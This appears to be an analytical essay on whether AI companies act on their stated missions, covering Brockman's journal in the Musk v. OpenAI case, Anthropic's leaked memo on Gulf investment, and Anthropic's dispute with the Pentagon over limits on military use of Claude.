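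OpenAI met the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced on September 9, 2026, that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would join its board and the SSC. The California memorandum had called for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had itself written that a director would "transition" to that role. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead, so the number of people on both boards stayed at nine, out of eleven Foundation directors. *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. It also suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, because it came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

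The appointment was more than the "bare minimum", though its timing is suspicious. The agreement did not require OpenAI to choose an expert on AI risk, let alone one who would say publicly that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano (2026) wrote this in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the day of the announcement, and added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. If he resigned in protest, it would embarrass the company badly. A cynical company could still accept that risk for the reassurance he brings, particularly with an attorney general investigating it. I therefore count the appointment as modest evidence of sincerity, at least on the part of the directors who chose him.

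The annual report on the mission was due in late October 2026. Delaware does not require PBCs to publish such reports, so the attorneys general had added the requirement. OpenAI had not published the report by early September, and it is unclear whether it met the deadline. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover when the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had, what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and whether the nonprofit's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Any of these details would help outsiders follow the advice in Christiano's statement to judge every AI developer "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

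## Greg Brockman's private journal and the Musk v. OpenAI trial

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, kept an electronic journal in 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to turn the nonprofit into a business. He didn't write it for outsiders, unlike OpenAI's tax filings and its agreements with the attorneys general, which the company knew outsiders would read. Parts of the journal became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Brockman and Sam Altman. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in February 2018, accused them of betraying the charity he had funded.

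Musk's lawyers obtained the journal through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side of an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from it on January 15, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sent the case to trial. The journal was still under seal at the time, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits. The next day, OpenAI published *The truth Elon left out* (2026), in which it quoted longer passages from the journal and accused Musk of cherry-picking.

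### The 2017 dispute over structure and control

By mid-2017, the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading AI researcher, guessed that July that the hardware for AGI would cost under $10 billion. In its motion to end Musk's case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) said it received $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020.

Musk broadly agreed that the structure had to change. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' messages, includes Brockman's report of a July conversation in which Musk said that a nonprofit had been the right structure at the start but "may not be the right one now". The founders fell out over who would control the new company. In September Brockman described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally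 have initial control", though he expected this to "change quickly" as the board grew to about 16 people, a quarter of whom he would appoint.

On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay". The next morning Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The following day Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who acted as go-between, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue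 with the nonprofit.

According to OpenAI, Musk soon specified the commitment he wanted: two more board seats for himself, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a non-solicitation agreement. The two men never accepted these terms. By November Musk was arguing that OpenAI should merge with Tesla, and they expected him to start a rival project there whatever they did.

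### What Brockman wrote

Press accounts have mixed up the sequence of the best-known entries and misquoted one of them. *Musk’s court fight against OpenAI produces more heat than light* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brockman as writing that it would be "warm to steal" the nonprofit from Musk, but he wrote "wrong to steal". The dates below come from the court's order.

| Date | What Brockman wrote | Longer passage in OpenAI's January post? |
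|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | No |
| November 6, 2017 | "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" | Yes |
| November 6, 2017, after meeting Musk | Converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" | Yes |
| Some days later | "it would be nice to be making the billions" | No |

"B-corp" is the founders' shorthand for a benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business took in 2025. OpenAI supplied context for the entries about honesty but not for those about money.

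Brockman asked himself the question about $1 billion while deciding whether to accept Musk's terms. He called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and wrote that accepting would ruin "our ability to choose" and "the economics". At trial, he explained that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, Local News Matters reported. He conceded in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but one that "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition*.

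The "Honest Thoughts" letter supports him on the second half of that. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They wrote that they had not pushed back on Musk's control because they thought their own equity was good enough, and that this attitude was wrong. People rarely invent an embarrassing motive to tell someone they are negotiating with, so money was almost certainly a real motive for Brockman in 2017.

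The letter could also be evidence that its writers cared about the mission. They opposed their richest backer over the danger of one man controlling AGI, and the for-profit deal collapsed the same day. If the deal had been good for them, this would suggest they were willing to make sacrifices for the mission. But Brockman's journal lists "the economics" among the things that Musk's terms would have ruined. If Brockman thought he would do better financially without Musk, he sacrificed little by opposing him.

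The meaning of the line about a lie changes most in context. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) placed it after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which makes it sound like a confession. Gonzalez Rogers placed it after a conversation between Brockman and Sutskever, and in OpenAI's longer version it comes before the notes on the meeting with Musk. Brockman first writes that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". After the sentence about a lie, he drafts what they could say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". He was looking for a way to avoid a promise he might break. According to his notes, they told Musk something close to the draft, that they wanted "to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there".

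Context makes much less difference to another line from the same day. Brockman imagined a "very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, and predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit, "just without him". The fight was hypothetical, but he and Sutskever had concluded that morning that "we truly want the b-corp". Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

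OpenAI answers that the two men had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a benefit corporation. But the October discussion that OpenAI describes was about a benefit corporation that included Musk, and Brockman was worried about concealing a wish for one without him. Most likely, Brockman avoided telling Musk a literal lie but knew he was leaving him with a false impression. That is a failing, though it concerns his candour towards a difficult partner rather than whether he believed in the mission.

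The meeting with Musk went better than Brockman had expected. Musk doubted that they could raise the money as a nonprofit but was "super supportive of us trying". Afterwards Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and convert it without him. The excerpt in Musk's court filing included the word "wrong", so the longer passage shows what prompted the thought but doesn't change its meaning. The thought is modest evidence in Brockman's favour, because he had nobody to impress in a private journal and someone who treated the whole project as a pretext would have been less likely to feel this scruple.

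*OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot* reports that Brockman said of this entry on the witness stand, "I think I meant it would actually serve the mission", but that it would be hard to look at himself in the mirror. By his account, he thought converting would serve the mission but would be wrong to do to Musk. He was a defendant testifying more than eight years later, and this recollection helps his case, but it fits the options he ranked on November 6, when he put a benefit corporation with an "appropriate control structure" first and a well-funded nonprofit second.

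The evidence is mixed on whether Brockman later did what he had condemned. OpenAI told Musk about its plans for a for-profit subsidiary, but it told him less than a donor of $38 million might have expected to hear. It created the subsidiary in March 2019, a year after Musk had resigned. The *OpenAI Email Archives* show Zilis telling Musk in March 2018 that Altman was designing an investment with capped returns. Altman sent Musk a term sheet that August and a draft announcement the following March. Musk raised no objection in reply, and asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. However, the court's order notes that nothing suggests Altman told him how high the profit cap was, or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of its assets out of the nonprofit. When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about an early version of the commercial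 plans in 2018, he wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew.

Some days after the "morally bankrupt" entry, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote the line about making the billions and raised the idea of switching to a for-profit company. "Making the money for us sounds great and all," he continued, according to court filings quoted by Newsday. His scruple had not lasted long, or at least had not stopped him from considering the switch.

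### How much weight a journal can bear

People write in journals to work out what they think, so an entry may record a settled intention, a mood, or an idea the writer soon dropped. On November 6 alone, Brockman wrote that he wanted Musk out, that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from him, and that their meeting had ended in the best possible outcome. A reader who treats any one of these statements as his real view has to explain why he also wrote the other two.

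Selection is a bigger problem. Musk's lawyers could search everything they had obtained for the most damaging lines, and OpenAI then chose which surrounding passages to publish. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a founder who cares mainly about the mission writes something embarrassing about money in 1% of journal entries, and one who cares mainly about money does so in 5%. If an outsider opened the journal at random and found such a line, the likelihood ratio would be 5 in favour of the money-minded founder. But suppose lawyers read 300 entries and report that they have found at least one. The probabilities of that are

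$$1-0.99^{300}\approx0.95\qquad\text{and}\qquad1-0.95^{300}\approx1.00,$$

for the mission-minded and the money-minded founder respectively, and the ratio falls to about 1.05. The mere existence of a damaging line in a long journal is barely evidence at all. (Real entries are not independent of one another, so the true ratio would be somewhat higher.) How often Brockman wrote about money, compared with safety or research, would be much more informative, and only someone with the whole journal could count.

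The $1 billion question deserves more weight than this calculation alone would give it, because Brockman asked it while he was deciding, and the letter and his own deposition support it. Still, none of these documents can establish whether money or the mission came first. In 2017, a founder who wanted to be rich would have preferred a for-profit company, and so would one who thought that AGI required billions of dollars and that Google would otherwise build it alone.

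Brockman's later conduct bears more directly on the ranking. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The question was fair, since Brockman had once thought $1 billion would make the work worthwhile. He had also never made the $100,000 donation he pledged when OpenAI began. Kahn reports that he held shares in the chip company Cerebras, without telling Musk, while OpenAI was discussing whether to acquire it. None of this proves that money came first, since most people who become rich keep most of what they have, but in each case he did not make a financial sacrifice that would have served the mission.

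The journal is good evidence of Brockman's state of mind in 2017, but he was only one of the founders. He also took the notes on what the others said, and even in his version they differed. Sutskever could "be made happy in the non-profit world", while Altman mostly wanted Brockman and Sutskever motivated and was willing to "figure out the b-corp" if they were unhappy. The journal is also nine years old, and OpenAI in 2017 had about 55 employees and no product to sell, so it is poor evidence of how the company will behave next year.

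Outsiders can't count on getting evidence like this again. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright have since asked for the journal too, a request OpenAI called a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360. Executives at every AI company have presumably noticed what happened to Brockman's notes, and may be less candid in their own.

### Musk's motives

Musk told the court that he had donated on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source. His private messages deserve the same scrutiny as Brockman's, and they reflect no better on him. In his court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted notes of a September 2017 call as evidence that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor". In the full sentence, which OpenAI published, Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic "and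 is B-corp or C-corp or something" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). The full sentence reverses the meaning of the excerpt, which context does not do for any of Brockman's lines.

In November 2015, before OpenAI existed, Musk suggested to Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". Two months later, Musk replied "Yup" to an email in which Sutskever told the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

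These emails, like the ones about equity, are in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, and they also contain evidence of sincere fear. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His own remedy in 2017 was a company that he would initially control. This applies the "better us" argument to a single person, which is why Brockman and Sutskever feared that he would keep control whatever he intended at the time. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman, who was hardly a neutral witness, testified that Musk also wanted control to pass to his children after his death.

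The Tesla proposal fits the same pattern. Gonzalez Rogers's order attributes to Musk the idea that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote that phrase in an email, but Musk forwarded it to Brockman and Sutskever with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right". A merger would have put OpenAI inside a company with a duty to its shareholders, a concern Sutskever had already raised about Tesla in September. Someone who objected in principle to mixing AGI with profit would not have suggested a merger.

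Money seems to have mattered less to Musk than control. He continued to pay OpenAI's rent until 2020, disclaimed any share in its for-profit subsidiary, and asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Giving up the damages was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because he also asked the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman, which would have helped his own company, xAI. In 2025 he had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

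Musk's conduct around the trial did not help him either. Kahn reports that shortly before it began, after Brockman proposed that both sides drop their claims, Musk warned Brockman that he and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". Musk also admitted in court that xAI had trained its models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, against OpenAI's terms of service. xAI has also reportedly given up its status as a benefit corporation. This reveals little about how xAI will behave, since the status barely restrains a company, but it is awkward for Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its legal form.

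### What the verdict settled

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. By then the main questions were whether the founders' dealings with Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether Altman and Brockman had broken it and unjustly enriched themselves. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that the jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers made the final decision.

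The finding is about when Musk knew enough to sue. Under the January order, his fraud claim was too late if he discovered the alleged deception, or should have, before August 2021, three years before he filed. The finding that he sued too late is consistent with the evidence that Altman had sent him the for-profit plans by 2019. It does not show whether Brockman had been candid with him in November 2017.

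Nobody in the case ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* describes an earlier ruling in which Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a charitable trust a "toss-up". Her most quoted remark about the journal, that it "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", is not a finding either, because a judge considering dismissal must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing it, here Musk's, and ask only whether a jury could agree with that side.

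A ruling on the merits would not have settled what motivated OpenAI's founders. Samuel Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that charities may own profitable subsidiaries, and that it was hard to see how the founders had defrauded Musk unless they had explicitly promised him never to create one. By that standard, the founders could have won while caring only about money, or lost because of one careless email despite fully believing in the mission. On any appeal, Musk would have to get past the time limit before a court considered the founders' promises.

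## Anthropic's leaked 2025 memo on Gulf investment

In July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told his staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message. Greg Brockman wrote his journal for himself, but Amodei had to explain to employees why a company that had publicly warned about authoritarian governments now wanted money from two of them.

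### Anthropic's position before the message

In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that "democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, a critical Intercept article about the Gulf investments, quotes his two reasons, which are to avoid "being overpowered by authoritarians" and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The first reason fits China much better than the UAE, a small country on good terms with the United States. The second also fits the UAE, where the US State Department's human rights report for 2024 cites credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and censorship.

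Anthropic had also once refused Gulf money. In early 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its 8% stake in Anthropic, The Block, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, the founders had the right to reject buyers, and the proceeds were to go to FTX's customers. Anthropic therefore turned away a possible shareholder without giving up any funding, which makes the refusal a much less costly signal than it looks.

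The refusal was narrower than some later accounts suggest. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) describes Anthropic as having first ruled out "the region's money", but the 2024 reports mention only Saudi Arabia. UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) dates MGX's first stake in Anthropic to 2024, the year Abu Dhabi launched MGX as an AI investment company. If that date is right, Anthropic already had Emirati money when Amodei wrote to his staff. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the message an "ethical reversal". It was certainly a reversal of attitude, since Anthropic would now seek billions of dollars from governments it had been wary of.

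### Amodei's argument

Laid out as a chain of premises, the message runs roughly as follows:

1. The Middle East has a huge amount of capital to invest, "easily $100B or more".
2. Without that capital, it is "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".
3. Anthropic ought to stay on the frontier. (This is the "better us" argument.)
4. Collective limits have failed. Anthropic had pressed for a ban on large AI data centres in the Gulf, and its competitors were now willing to use them.
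5. An investor with a purely financial stake gets little influence over the technology.

Amodei concluded that Anthropic should take Gulf money on narrow terms. He admitted that this would enrich "dictators", called that "a real downside", and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The American Bazaar also quotes him as writing "I really wish we weren't in this position".

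The first premise is well supported. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, manages more than $580 billion, according to Zawya, and MGX's first fund alone has $49 billion.

The second premise looks weaker now than it did in 2025. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's IPO prospectus. The IPO raised another $81.3 billion in November, according to *Anthropic's record IPO brings Abu Dhabi's MGX a $20 billion paper gain* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian.

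MGX can have supplied only a small part of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised. After the first day of trading, MGX reported a paper gain of about $20 billion on its stake. If its shares had tripled in value on average, it had paid about $10 billion for them, and if they had grown fivefold, about $5 billion. Either sum is less than a tenth of the total. Qatar's contribution would add to this, but Anthropic could probably have found the money elsewhere.

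Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, and Anthropic did need capital. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times its cash. The premise is harder to defend for the later rounds. When Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, it named more than 35 investors, and by May investors valued it at $965 billion. It could have left MGX out without losing much. It may have felt unable to turn away an existing backer, which would be a mild case of the influence played down in premise 5.

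Another problem with premise 5 is that an investor with a purely financial stake has no say in Anthropic's decisions but can still spend its profits on AI's supply chain. Amodei thought the main danger was authoritarian control of that supply chain, meaning the chips and the large computing sites where developers train models. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX and its partners have bought a data-centre company, Aligned, and committed a further $5 billion to expanding it. MGX's gain on Anthropic equals about two-fifths of its first fund.

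### Favouring a ban while doing the banned thing

Amodei expected people to call him a hypocrite. He answered that one can consistently want a practice banned for everyone and still reluctantly adopt it if the ban fails and others go ahead. Taken by itself, this argument is right. A shopkeeper who wants the law to close every shop on Sundays can consistently open on Sundays until it does, because closing alone would lose customers and give nobody else a day off.

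A small model shows how far the reasoning goes. Suppose there are four developers, and each one that takes Gulf money does harm *m* to the world. Suppose also that if one developer abstains while the other three take the money, it falls behind, and that this costs the world *d*, because the abstainer is the careful one. The careful developer then faces three possible outcomes:

$$\text{ban: }0\qquad\text{all four take it: }-4m\qquad\text{only the others take it: }-3m-d$$

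The developer prefers a ban to a free-for-all whenever *m* is above zero. Without a ban, it should join the others if −4*m* is greater than −3*m* − *d*, which simplifies to

$$d>m.$$

If *d* is 3 and *m* is 1, the developer's outcome is 0 under a ban, −4 if it takes the money when everyone else does, and −6 if it abstains while the others take it. It can therefore sincerely campaign for the ban and still take the money if the campaign fails. If *m* is 5 instead, the outcomes are 0, −20 and −18, so it should abstain even when everyone else takes the money.

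The other three do the same harm in both of the last two outcomes, so that harm cancels out when the two are compared. Rivals' doing something is therefore no excuse on its own. It matters only if it makes abstaining a bigger sacrifice, or if one more participant does less damage than the first did. This can happen with shop hours, but not with selling spying tools to a secret police force, because the tenth seller's tools do their own harm to the people they are used against.

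The argument can excuse almost anything when the company alone decides how big *d* is. Someone who believes humanity's future depends on his company being at the frontier will see falling behind as a catastrophe, so he will judge *d* to be larger than nearly any *m*. By that reasoning, Anthropic should have followed its rivals into Gulf data centres. Amodei's argument deserves more credit than this because he set a limit. Anthropic would take Gulf money but not hand over the supply chain, though competitors were prepared to. When a company names something it will refuse even at a competitive disadvantage, it gives outsiders a way to check whether its reluctance is real.

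Still, the principle doesn't quite fit the case. Anthropic had campaigned against large data centres in the Gulf, then raised money there to make up for the advantage its rivals were getting. Raising money was milder than the practice it wanted banned, and better conduct than the hypocrisy Amodei was answering. But Anthropic's reluctance about the money would be convincing if it had also wanted a ban on raising money in the Gulf, and its campaign against data centres does not establish that it ever did.

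A sincere supporter of a ban would probably also keep asking for it after joining in. Continuing to call for limits on Gulf projects would be informative because it could annoy Gulf shareholders. Anthropic continued to warn about authoritarian AI and published a policy paper on the subject in May 2026. According to The Intercept, the paper concentrated on China and left out Anthropic's Emirati investor.

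### The record since July 2025

Amodei's message can serve as a test set in advance, since he wrote it before Anthropic had taken most of the money. He predicted that Gulf investors would gain "some soft power", because a company hoping for more money in the next round finds it harder to say no in this one. He wrote that Anthropic should "hold firm" if they asked for more than a financial stake.

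The investment came quickly. Zawya reports that QIA first invested in September 2025 and then took part in the next two rounds. QIA (2026) announced its February increase, and Anthropic listed QIA among the round's significant investors and MGX among its co-leaders. In May, GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead the next round, listed MGX as a significant investor. Varghese adds that MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public.

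| Date | Amount raised | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX (co-leader) and QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX and QIA |
| November 2026 (public offering) | $81.3 billion | MGX |

Neither of the 2026 investor lists includes a Saudi fund, so Anthropic may have kept to its 2024 refusal of Saudi money. The lists are weak evidence of this, because QIA invested in May and was not listed among the significant investors.

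The more important question is what Anthropic gave in return. Its large computing deals of August 2026 were all for American sites. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for capacity in West Virginia. A source told CNA that another deal, worth $35 billion, was for a data centre in Texas (*Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says*, 2026). *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that GIC and the investment firm Macquarie will pay for new data centres in the United States. The first two deals cover only a tenth of Anthropic's commitments, but a large Gulf site would be hard to hide, and Anthropic's Gulf backers would have good reason to announce one.

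Some of Anthropic's competitors did what Amodei had said they would. State-backed companies are building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah names OpenAI among the foreign partners that the Gulf's projects depend on (*Gulf data-centre projects move ahead despite the risks of war*, 2026).

Anthropic appears to have kept its promise on data centres. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because the promise turned out to be easy to keep. Outsiders don't know whether MGX or QIA ever asked for a data centre, so Anthropic may never have had to refuse one. The American war against Iran also gave any developer a commercial reason to build elsewhere; at its height, the builders in Abu Dhabi had to take measures to protect their workers. And investors were competing to give Anthropic money, so each had less bargaining power. A real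 test would have been an offer of billions that Anthropic badly needed, on condition that it train its models in Abu Dhabi.

The evidence on access is less clear. The Intercept examined internet records that link website names to servers, and found that both MGX and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate and one of MGX's founding partners, had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. This does not look like a concession, because thousands of companies buy Claude. No special privilege, such as looser rules on surveillance or early use of a restricted model, has come to light.

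G42 is still an awkward customer for Anthropic to have. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. In 2020 Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, linked him and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the *New York Times* had exposed as an Emirati surveillance tool. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic condemned China's government for using AI to "repress dissidents". Nobody has shown that G42 uses Claude in this way, but Amodei's second reason for wanting democracies to lead applies to organizations like it.

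### The critics and the defence

The Intercept concludes that Anthropic is "as calculating and ethically flexible as any of its competitors". Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the publication that the UAE resembles China in its use of AI surveillance. He said that Abu Dhabi's stake makes Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look "more based on a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy". Tokson thinks the rhetoric is meant to persuade Washington to regulate AI companies lightly by presenting their profits as a matter of national security. He mostly agrees, however, with Anthropic's calls to restrict chip exports to China.

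Tokson's inference works only if a sincere supporter of democracy would have been much less likely than a cynic to take the money. Someone who accepted the "better us" argument might well have taken it. MGX also invests in Anthropic's rivals. It helped lead a $122 billion round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for xAI. If Anthropic had refused, Abu Dhabi would still have owned stakes in frontier AI developers, and Anthropic would have had somewhat less money than competitors it considers less careful. Anthropic's investors are also poor evidence of whether it wants light regulation from Washington, and its lobbying is much better evidence.

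The best defence of Anthropic is that it always objected to authoritarian governments controlling powerful AI, and that MGX and QIA have no such control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. An outside investor could buy many shares without being able to change any policy. The funds' profits probably don't add much to repression either. Hacking a dissident's phone costs very little for a state with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest, and the UAE was doing it long before it could invest in Anthropic.

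This defence is strong on control and surveillance but weaker on the supply chain, where large sums make a difference and MGX is already spending them. It also leaves out reputation. The National (2026) reports that MGX publicly celebrated its part in the May round, saying it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Each time Anthropic accepts MGX's money, it lets a fund whose chairman runs his country's security services present itself as a patron of safe AI.

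Amodei disliked enriching dictators, but by his own account he did so anyway to keep Anthropic at the frontier. In this case, at least, he put the company's position ahead of that objection, whatever his reasons for wanting Anthropic at the frontier.

### How much a leaked staff message can show

A leak lets outsiders compare the reasons a company gives in private with the ones it gives in public. Amodei's memo contains no admission that safety was a useful slogan and the point was to get rich, which would have been devastating. But this is only slight evidence in his favour, because a cynical chief executive would hardly have admitted that to a large staff on Slack, least of all to people who had joined because they believed in the mission. He would have given them the same reasons as a sincere one.

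Amodei must also have known that the message might leak, but parts of it don't read as if he wrote them for the public. He discussed the charge of hypocrisy under the heading "Comms Headache" and called outside commentators "very stupid", which a press office would not have approved. The rudeness suggests that he was being fairly candid. His admission about dictators is weaker evidence of candor than it might seem, because employees would have learned who the investors were as soon as Anthropic announced them, and it was better for him to raise the objection first.

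As with Brockman's journal, selection matters here, because employees leak the messages that trouble them rather than the routine ones. This message is still stronger evidence than most leaks, because in it Amodei explained a decision that Anthropic then carried out. When another of his messages leaked in March 2026, Amodei said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", according to Fortune (2026). He could not easily say that about the Gulf message, in which he went through the objections and answered them.

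Anthropic wrote publicly in its May 2026 paper that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Amodei had told his staff privately that authoritarian governments must not control the chips and data centres but may share in the profits. The two rules are compatible, and neither is a lie. But someone who had read only the public one would probably have been surprised to learn that Abu Dhabi was buying more of the company that same month. The leaked message showed that Anthropic had thought about the difference and decided it was acceptable.

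## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its founders' pledges to give away shares

In July 2025 Dario Amodei prioritized keeping Anthropic at the frontier over his dislike of enriching dictators. Seven months later he risked that position over two limits on how the American military could use Claude. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to go public, and its prospectus described pledges by its seven founders to give away 80% of their shares. The dispute and the pledges both look like large sacrifices, but how much they reveal about motive depends on what the people involved expected to lose and what they kept.

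### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its ordinary one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without a human decision.

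In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

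On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

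That afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and said it had made explicit that domestic surveillance would be illegal under existing law. Sceptics pointed out that the government considers some surveillance lawful, such as buying commercial data about Americans in bulk. OpenAI later admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further restrictions on intelligence agencies.

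A developer who trusted the law to set the limits could have signed OpenAI's first contract in good conscience. The second round of negotiation is more awkward for OpenAI, because it shows that the Pentagon would accept tighter terms and that OpenAI had not insisted on them the first time.

### Amodei's leaked message

On February 27 Amodei wrote an angry message to his staff, which The Information published the following week. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", its employees "gullible", and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public "straight up lies". He thought the government disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its "red lines". On March 5 he apologised for the tone and said he had written the message within hours of a chaotic series of announcements.

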